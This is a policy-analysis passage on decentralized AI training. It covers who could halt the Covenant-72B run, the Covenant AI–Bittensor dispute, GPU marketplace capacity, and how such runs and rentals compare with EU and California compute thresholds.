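Nobody vetted the peers, but the run depended on a few organizations, most importantly Covenant AI. Its staff wrote the software, prepared the training text and put it online for peers to download. They also changed the learning settings during the run, for example by extending the schedule when fewer peers took part than expected. If Covenant AI had stopped, the peers could have tried to continue from a saved copy of the model, but someone would have had to take over this work.

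The validator controlled which peers counted. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most cryptocurrency at stake published the list of selected peers and gave newcomers the location of the current model. Such a validator could exclude a peer immediately, but it would have only the peer's ID, and the same owner might return under another. It could also halt the run by ceasing to publish the list.

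Every update passed through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Each peer uploaded its updates to its own storage area there and shared the access details with the others, so even a peer that was anonymous on the blockchain had an arrangement with an ordinary company. Lidin and colleagues don't report what Cloudflare knew about these customers, but their traffic would have been noticeable. If 24 peers each downloaded 17 updates of 2 GB, they moved about 800 GB per round and more than 50 TB per day, in bursts about 21 minutes apart. Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by suspending the accounts, but the software uses a common storage standard, so the peers could have moved to a competitor.

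Bittensor's governors could have cut off the rewards. CVJ.CH's German-language article *Bittensor und TAO* describes the blockchain as controlled by the Opentensor Foundation and running on "proof of authority", meaning that approved operators process the transactions. Stopping payments wouldn't switch off any GPUs, but few owners would run a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars unpaid for three months.

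The data centers had the most direct control over the machines, but they probably knew less than anyone else involved about what the machines were doing. Lidin and colleagues don't report where the servers were, or whether the peers owned or rented them. A data center or marketplace host with one peer would have seen eight busy GPUs and regular traffic. Unplugging them would only have opened a place for one of the spare peers. To stop the run this way, several data centers would have had to realize that they were hosting parts of the same job and act together. A peer that rented its server may well have given its name to the supplier, but the supplier would have had no obvious reason to connect that customer with Covenant-72B.

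These powers work only during training. Each peer had a full copy of the model, and Covenant AI published the finished and intermediate versions under a license that lets anyone use them. After that, no validator, storage company or data center could withdraw the model.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

In April 2026, about a month after publishing the results, Covenant AI left Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled the network. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German news report, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor of "decentralization theater" and called its central promise a lie. He said that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, had much more control than the public was led to believe. Steeves had worked with Dare before and is a co-author of the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

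Covenant AI accused Bittensor of suspending payments to its subnets, taking away its moderation rights and unilaterally downgrading its infrastructure. It also claimed that conspicuous sales of cryptocurrency during the conflict had put it under financial pressure. BTC-ECHO stresses that nobody had independently confirmed these claims. TAO's price fell by about 18 percent on the news.

BTC-ECHO reports no direct reply from Steeves to the individual accusations, but it does report an announcement from his circle that Bittensor would develop a new model of subnet ownership, tied more closely to locked-up cryptocurrency. The announcement implies that the problem is how easily founders can leave. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services, states more openly that subnet operators could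 previously sell their holdings and leave without any penalty in the governance system, and that the proposed rules would discourage this. The post also warns that the change would give more power to those who can afford to lock up large amounts for a long time. Dare reportedly drafted the proposal before he left.

If Covenant AI's account is accurate, a few people at Bittensor could stop paying for a training run they disliked. That would undermine the claim of decentralization, but it would also give a government or court someone to approach about a dangerous run. CVJ.CH's description of the blockchain supports the same conclusion, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

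The subnet continued after its founders left. BlockEden.xyz reported on April 22 that a new team from the community had renamed it Teutonic and planned to start training a 1-trillion-parameter model in mid-to-late May. This was only an announcement, and the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much computing a run takes. But the plan suggests that persuading the original organizers to quit might not be enough to end training on a subnet, as long as others can use the code and Bittensor keeps paying.

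### Other decentralized runs

Covenant-72B was not the first large decentralized training run or the first open one. The table estimates the training compute of several others as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Who could take part | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
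| Node0-7.5B (September 2025) | Open | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Open | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | Open | 8 billion | 531.8 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | Open | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP |

INTELLECT-1, a 2024 project by Prime Intellect, is the most useful comparison for communication time. According to Lidin and colleagues, its approved participants used DiLoCo to train it on up to 14 machines at once, with a total of 112 H100s. The machines alternated between about 38 minutes of calculation and an average of 8.3 minutes of communication, so the GPUs were calculating about 82 percent of the time. Covenant AI's reported 94.5 percent for a model seven times as large would be a clear improvement, if the 70-second figure holds up. INTELLECT-1's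 organizers could also decide who joined, which nobody did for Covenant-72B, though their approval may not have involved a formal identity check.

Covenant-72B took eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, but only about 1.7 times as much as the first run of Nous Research's Psyche Consilience. The difference in quality between Covenant-72B and Consilience was much larger, as Consilience scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. Before Covenant-72B, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

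The research company Pluralis takes a different approach, which could admit people with much cheaper hardware. Its paper *A third path protocol learning* explains that earlier decentralized runs had given every participant an identical copy of the whole model. Pluralis splits the model, so each machine works on one part and passes its results to the next. No participant needs enough memory for the whole model or ends up with a complete copy, but the machines have to communicate during each training step, which is difficult over slow connections.

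Pluralis reports that more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world took part in training Node0-7.5B. Salad's hosts and many Vast.ai hosts own this kind of hardware. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists two larger models from 2026. Pluralis-8B took about 15 times as much computing as Node0 but only about a nineteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Pluralis describes the 13-billion-parameter run in September as a systems test, which explains why it used so little text. So far, the open runs have used either a few powerful servers or many ordinary GPUs on a much smaller job.

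A blockchain company, 0G Labs (2026), disputes that Covenant-72B set a record. In a press release on March 24, it claimed to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. The research behind the claim is *DiLoCoX* (2025), which reports that a model of that size can be trained over a 1-gigabit-per-second network, 357 times faster than with ordinary methods on such a network.

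0G Labs points out that its model is 48 percent larger than Covenant-72B, but a larger model can take less computing to train if it uses much less text. The press release doesn't give the number of tokens, any test scores or the number of participants, and it doesn't claim that strangers could join. It also calls the research peer-reviewed but cites only a preprint server, which doesn't peer-review papers. 0G Labs said in March that it had begun training the model again in public and would release the weights when it finished. Outsiders could compare the two runs properly if they had those weights and a token count.

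## How much training compute the marketplaces could supply

Covenant AI paid cryptocurrency to owners of powerful servers who helped train Covenant-72B. A developer who couldn't attract such owners might try to rent similar servers from marketplaces instead. The size of the model would then depend on how many suitable GPUs the developer could rent at once, which may be far fewer than the marketplaces advertise.

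### From advertised GPUs to a training run

The number of machines a marketplace advertises on its website may include some that are offline and others that don't exist, as io.net found in 2024. Other customers are already using some of the machines that are online. Only some of the rest can usefully work on a single training run, because each machine needs enough memory, a fast connection and an owner who keeps it running for weeks.

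Vast.ai had nearly 20,000 GPUs in 5,000 machines from more than 1,000 hosts, 48 percent more than a year earlier, according to its March 4 post *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (2026). That is an average of about four GPUs per machine and 20 per host. The company doesn't break the total down by model, but a good part must be gaming cards, since *Vast.ai's 2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 machines had RTX 5090s.

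Akash's figures are closer to what a renter could get, because they separate the GPUs in use from the total. In November 2024, Akash Network listed 645 GPUs, with 427 in use. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the research firm Messari, gives averages of 334 GPUs and 84 in use for the first quarter of 2026, both down more than 57 percent from the previous quarter. By June, Akash's data showed 249 GPUs, with 119 in use, according to indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a post on a personal website.

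| Period | GPUs on Akash | In use | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 645 | 427 | 66% |
| Late 2025 (average, from the reported percentage falls) | about 790 | about 200 | 25% |
| Early 2026 (average) | 334 | 84 | 25% |
| June 2026 | 249 | 119 | 48% |

TokenPost reports that the share in use in early 2026 was 33.7 percent, but 84 out of 334 is 25 percent. Akash Network reports higher figures in its review of 2025, with "1,000+ GPUs deployed" and an average utilization of 60 percent. The GPU count might include every GPU that joined during the year. The 60 percent average is hard to reconcile with the last quarter unless earlier months were much busier.

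A developer who came to Akash in June 2026 could therefore have rented at most 130 GPUs without waiting for another customer to finish, and some of those were probably gaming cards. Other networks have larger pools. Salad's million GPU hours a month in March 2024 equaled about 1,400 gaming PCs running around the clock. Chutes is a Bittensor platform that runs AI models for customers, and its *Node Growth Analytics* listed 600 H200s and 24 B200s in June 2026. These are powerful data-center chips, but a platform that can spread customers' requests over hundreds of GPUs can't necessarily combine them for training.

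Adding up the marketplaces' totals would count some GPUs more than once, because a cloud company can offer the same machine both directly and through a marketplace.

### What testers could rent on GPU.net and Clore

When Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested GPU.net for SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX 2.0 (*GPU.net*, November 2025), it had one of the largest advertised supplies. The company claimed on its homepage to offer 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers, with H100s at $2.15 an hour. But the testers got a "Booking Error" for every SXM H100 and H200. SXM GPUs connect directly to others in the same server, and developers generally prefer them for large training runs.

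They eventually rented one H100 on an ordinary plug-in card and a machine with two L40S chips, a less powerful model. Each machine started in about two minutes. One had no GPU drivers, and the other lacked Docker, the program commonly used to run containers. A developer would have to fix problems like these on every machine before starting a shared job.

GPU.net gave the machines' locations only as "North America" and "Australia". The testers found that the H100 was in NexGen Cloud's data center in Montreal and the L40S was in Sharon AI's data center in Melbourne. Both are ordinary cloud companies, so some of the supply on "decentralized" marketplaces comes from identifiable businesses that can switch off a machine, answer a court order and adopt the kind of customer checks that regulators have proposed for clouds. But NexGen might know only that GPU.net was its customer, and would then have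 to ask GPU.net who was using the H100.

The testers saw only two machines, and only from what was available, so the test doesn't show how much of GPU.net's supply comes from cloud companies or whether the 121,000 GPUs exist. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* rates NexGen's own service Bronze, one level above GPU.net, so a customer might do better by going to the same data center directly.

Clore is a marketplace of hobbyists and small crypto miners. Nanos and colleagues had trouble creating an account there and don't describe renting a machine, so their review doesn't show how many GPUs Clore could supply. They also doubted that the platform had the security, storage and networking that users expect from a GPU cluster. Clore's *Rent H100* page advertises the chip at $2.40 an hour, with no sales call or quota request.

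Machines can also be real and online but already taken. When Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested Hydra Host, a broker for data centers' GPUs, eight GPU models were "at capacity", including the A100 and B200. The H100s and H200s still available came in groups of eight, in Vietnam, India, Washington and Japan. A developer could rent several of those groups, but it would then have to train across continents.

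Ordinary GPU clouds have had shortages too. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in 2026 even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find, and that half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out. Marketplaces might attract more GPU owners as prices rise, but they also receive customers the clouds have turned away.

### What revenue suggests about use

Revenue is a useful check on listed capacity because hosts can list GPUs for free, but customers have to pay to use them. Akash's leases brought in $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026, 45 percent less than in the previous quarter, according to TokenPost. At GPU.net's H100 price of $2.15 an hour, that would pay for about 118,000 hours, enough to keep 55 H100s running all quarter. The actual leases included cheaper GPUs and jobs that used no GPU. The number of new leases rose by 27 percent over the same period, so customers were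 apparently starting more but smaller jobs.

Akash's daily revenue rose from $2,297 in February to about $4,950 in May, according to a proposal to token holders cited by indiebuidl. The May figure would pay for 96 H100s around the clock.

According to *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026), total compute spending on Akash over the network's whole history passed $5 million that quarter.

Vast.ai is much larger. When it published its March count, it had more than 14,000 paying customers a month, and its monthly revenue had just passed $1 million for the first time. It is unclear from the post whether revenue means everything renters paid or only Vast.ai's commission. If it means everything, customers paid an average of about $71 each that month, enough for 33 hours on an H100. The total would also be only 7 cents an hour for each listed GPU, which suggests that many were idle or very cheap. If revenue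 means only the commission, renters spent several times more.

### The arithmetic of a large run

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 500 H100s running for 90 days would perform:

500 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about three times the training compute of Covenant-72B. Renting the GPUs at $2.15 per GPU-hour would cost $2.3 million, nine times Akash's lease revenue for the first quarter of 2026.

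Two laws, summarized in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), set much higher thresholds. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report safety incidents and be open about their practices, with penalties of up to $1 million.

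| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days at 40% |
|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (Covenant-72B) | about 155 |
| 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 500 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | about 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California SB 53) | about 32,000 |

These duties apply to the model's developer. A marketplace doesn't have to identify a renter just because the renter's job approaches 10^25 FLOP, and it might not know that several rentals belonged to one job.

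If one customer rented every GPU on Vast.ai for 90 days, they could pass the European threshold but not the Californian one. The marketplace's 20,000 GPUs could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time if they were all H100s. The total would be about 2 × 10^25 if they were all RTX 4090 gaming cards, which have about a third of the H100's peak speed by the measure in US export rules. Both estimates assume that thousands of unlike machines could train together as efficiently as a data center. The 249 GPUs on Akash in June 2026 couldn't reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days even if they were all H100s. All the money customers had spent on Akash by March 2026 would buy about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at $2.15 per GPU-hour.

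GPU.net's 121,000 GPUs would be enough for both thresholds if they were all H100s and available to one customer. The largest AI data centers have that many GPUs at one site. Suppliers had delivered at least 131,000 of a planned 450,000 GPUs to the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, by August 2026, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. Even if those 131,000 chips were no faster than H100s, they could do the work of the 500-GPU run in about eight hours.

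### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, the research institute Epoch AI concluded that training a frontier model over the internet is probably feasible, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough GPUs for it this decade.

Speed looks like the obvious obstacle. Suppose participants upload at 60 megabits per second, a typical speed for a home, and exchange a full update after every step. According to Epoch AI, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take them about 5,000 years. Longer gaps between exchanges and smaller updates make an enormous difference. INTELLECT-1 used only fairly simple versions of both, and Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would have allowed a model eight times as large. Developers normally increase the amount of text in proportion to the model, so the training compute would have grown by 8 ×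 8 = 64. Exchanging updates while the GPUs are still calculating might allow a model twice as large again, and another fourfold increase in compute:

6 × 10^22 × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

By this estimate, a training run over the internet could exceed the European threshold. Much of the estimate is extrapolation, because developers have not yet tried many of these techniques together or at such a scale.

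Model quality also falls as more machines train separately. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so the developer would need 1.5 times as much to make up for it. If each further eightfold increase multiplies the requirement by 1.5 again, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data center. The legal thresholds are based on the number of operations, so a decentralized run could cross one and still produce a weaker model than a data center would with the same number of operations.

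Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, was less optimistic about the internet. In 2025 he told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible because the connections were too slow and unreliable. The December analysis gives more weight to the newer methods, and Covenant-72B's results support that analysis at a much smaller scale.

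Epoch AI was less confident about the supply of GPUs. The compute used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take about five years to close, and Epoch AI estimated five and a half, or around mid-2031. Both estimates depend on this growth continuing, which becomes harder once a project has to attract many thousands of GPUs.

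Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to judge how far decentralized training could go. Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. A 100-day run at that speed would reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues count 280,000 GPUs in that network at its peak but warn against applying its total directly to AI, which is a very different kind of work. The other network, Bitcoin, uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money could pay for an AI data center of roughly one gigawatt, enough for about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, and their owners bought them because mining was profitable.

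From these cases, Epoch AI infers that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that the current pace, 20-fold a year, could last three to six years. But at that pace, 50-fold growth takes 1.3 years and 5,000-fold growth takes 2.8. The pace would therefore have to slow sooner than Epoch AI suggests, which supports its doubts that decentralized runs will catch up this decade.

Epoch AI's estimate for the largest active network may also be too high. In December 2025, it estimated that the network training Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. But the training run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP over about 91 days, which averages only 6 × 10^16 per second, 15 times less than the estimate. The estimate is close to the combined 8-bit peak of 24 peers with eight B200s each, so Epoch AI may have counted the chips' peak speed. Going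 by the average, the frontier data center was about 5,000 times faster.

Growth of 20 times a year would have taken the largest decentralized run to around 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, published in March, was within the range Epoch AI had given for the largest runs of 2025, and the Pluralis runs of May and September were smaller. These three runs aren't enough to show that growth has slowed, since others may have been larger or may still be under way. The 1-trillion-parameter model that the Teutonic team announced in April would pass 10^25 FLOP if it were trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, with every parameter used for every token. At Covenant-72B's average training speed, that would take more than five years, so the team would need a much larger network.

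### One owner's data centers or many owners' machines

People often use "distributed" and "decentralized" training interchangeably. Kryś and colleagues propose reserving "distributed" for a run that one organization coordinates across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. A "decentralized" run uses a community's machines and has no central coordinator. They knew of no fully decentralized project in 2025. Covenant-72B wasn't fully decentralized either, because its participants depended on Covenant AI and a validator.

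Large companies also have reasons to spread out their training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, so that a company would not need to find all that electricity in one place. Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first, but a government could easily find the owner whether the training used one site or many.

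Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could oversee AI computing, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information about customers who split a job among several providers. Their argument is convincing for frontier training but less helpful for smaller runs, because Vast.ai alone has more than 1,000 hosts, many of which don't need large deliveries of chips.

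A developer who rents 60 servers from 60 hosts doesn't fit neatly into either of the definitions in Kryś and colleagues, because the machines have many owners but a single customer decides what they do. If the authorities could identify that customer, they could stop the run, whereas Covenant-72B's participants could in principle have found another organizer if theirs had been stopped. A customer check on a marketplace would therefore be more valuable for a rented run than for a community one.

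Kryś and colleagues are concerned about three effects of decentralized training. It could give more people access to powerful AI, including people who would misuse it. If a network eventually needed no coordinator, nobody could shut down a dangerous model during or after training. And a developer could more easily escape notice by dividing a run among several suppliers, which they call compute structuring. Suppliers might detect this by comparing how much data their customers' machines exchange and with whom, but that is difficult unless they share information. Rahman concludes that distributed training could undermine rules based on compute unless regulators also act to detect it.

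Kryś and colleagues also see benefits. Communities could own models collectively instead of depending on a few large companies. Hospitals, carmakers and others with private data could help train a model without sending the data to a central organization. This might produce models better suited to local needs and make it easier for countries to cooperate.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene in decentralized AI if it stays well behind the frontier and society has time to develop defenses. They don't take a position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall. They estimated that decentralized-training startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. The startups hoped to match OpenAI's advanced reasoning model o3 by the end of that year, but Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, was still far from that level.

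### Price, reliability and stolen weights

Marketplaces are often cheaper than ordinary clouds. Vast.ai claims that its prices are generally a third to a fifth of theirs, but the difference is smaller for an H100. Alpha One Index's *AI Infrastructure Index* (2026), an unsigned collection of prices, lists H100s in March at $1.87 to $3.50 an hour on Vast.ai, $3.67 on Google Cloud and $3.93 on Amazon Web Services. At those prices, Vast.ai is about 5 to 52 percent cheaper than the two clouds.

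Splitting a large run among many hosts could wipe out that saving. Five hundred H100s would fill about 63 eight-GPU servers, close to 8 × 8. Epoch AI estimates that each eightfold increase in the number of servers requires 1.5 times as much compute to get an equally good model, so the developer would need about 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as much. Even Vast.ai's cheapest H100 would then effectively cost $4.21 an hour, more than Amazon's price. The estimate is rough, and better methods may reduce the loss, but a developer who wanted only the best model for the money would have little reason to rent this way.

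Unreliable hosts add to the cost. If each of the 63 servers is available 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, all 63 will be available at once only 53 percent of the time. At the 99.99 percent that Vast.ai favors for "verified" machines, the figure is 99.4 percent. Nanos and colleagues compare renting on Vast.ai to "rolling the dice" because the quality of the machines varies. A developer can keep spare servers, as Covenant AI did, but would have to pay for them even if the run never used them.

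The developer would also have to trust the hosts. In a run like Covenant-72B, every server holds a complete copy of the model, so any of 63 hosts could steal the weights. Pluralis's method of splitting the model reduces this risk. Confidential computing could also help where the hardware supports it, but in July 2026 Akash Network acknowledged that requesting a protected environment doesn't prove that the renter received one, and it was still developing tools to verify this. Vast.ai reports that it passed SOC 2 security audits in 2025. This is reassuring about the company's own systems, but the auditors presumably didn't inspect all of its hosts' machines.

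These drawbacks matter most to a company whose model is worth stealing and less to a project that plans to publish its weights, although a malicious host could still tamper with the training. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* maintains that decentralized training has "no core technical blocker". Pluralis has a commercial interest in the question, but even if it is right, price and lack of trust may discourage developers who can get a normal data center contract. The marketplaces' remaining appeal is to people who can't get such a contract, need the machines only briefly, or prefer not to give a name.

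### Fine-tuning and running open models

Most of these obstacles disappear if the renter starts with a finished model that someone else has published. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller set of text, to teach it a style, a subject or a task. The same formula gives a rough idea of the computing it takes. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of new text:

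6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

One server with eight H100s at 40 percent utilization could do this in under four hours. Adjusting every weight in the usual way would take more memory than the server's GPUs have, but developers commonly leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Alpha One Index puts the cost of one such method at as little as $3,500 for a million examples. Covenant AI's chat training was larger, using 14.8 billion tokens and about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That would take the same server a little over three weeks, while training the original model would take it years.

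Reinforcement learning, another form of further training, suits scattered machines especially well. The model attempts many problems, software scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. The machines that produce the attempts don't have to exchange updates with one another. Prime Intellect used more than 800 such machines to build INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, producing the attempts took four times as much computing as adjusting the weights.

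The resulting model was less impressive than the way its training was organized. Kryś and colleagues point to later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they couldn't tell whether the scattered machines or the training method was the cause. Transformer reports that more reinforcement learning could make decentralized training harder to monitor. Erdil cautioned that researchers didn't yet understand this kind of training well.

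Running a model takes even less equipment. A 70-billion-parameter model occupies about 140 GB at two bytes per weight. Alpha One Index adds 20 percent for working memory, bringing the total to 168 GB, but recommends two H100s, which have only 160 GB between them, so three would be safer. Compressing each weight to four bits reduces the model to about 35 GB, which fits on a single H100.

Marketplaces already do this kind of work in volume. According to Javed, AkashML, a service that runs open models on Akash, was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day through the model-access site OpenRouter in early 2026. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so running all of those tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations a day. Seven H100s could do that at 40 percent utilization, though running a model usually uses the chips less efficiently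 than training does.

Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't give everyone access to its abilities, because running it on a large scale takes specialized chips that most people can't afford to buy. Governments therefore still have somewhere to intervene. Hourly rental weakens this argument for small and medium-sized uses. Someone who could never afford to buy an H100 can rent one for an evening, and some marketplaces require only an email address and a little cryptocurrency.

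Compute thresholds offer little help here. Rahman describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, which is far stricter than any current law. The four-hour job would still be more than 2,000 times too small for the ban to apply. The revoked US Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, compared with 10^26 for others, because the danger of a specialized model depends less on its size. But that rule also concerned large training runs, and a renter who adapts or runs a published model benefits from training that someone else has already done.

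An operator can't pick out a harmful job of this kind by its size, because thousands of students, artists and small companies also rent one server for a few hours. It could ask all of them for identification, which would reduce their privacy, or check only accounts that have drawn a complaint. The case for either depends on what Kryś and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk a service adds beyond what people could do without it. A marketplace adds little risk when a user already owns a powerful GPU or can open an ordinary cloud account, and more when a user can't afford the hardware and doesn't want a cloud company to know who they are.
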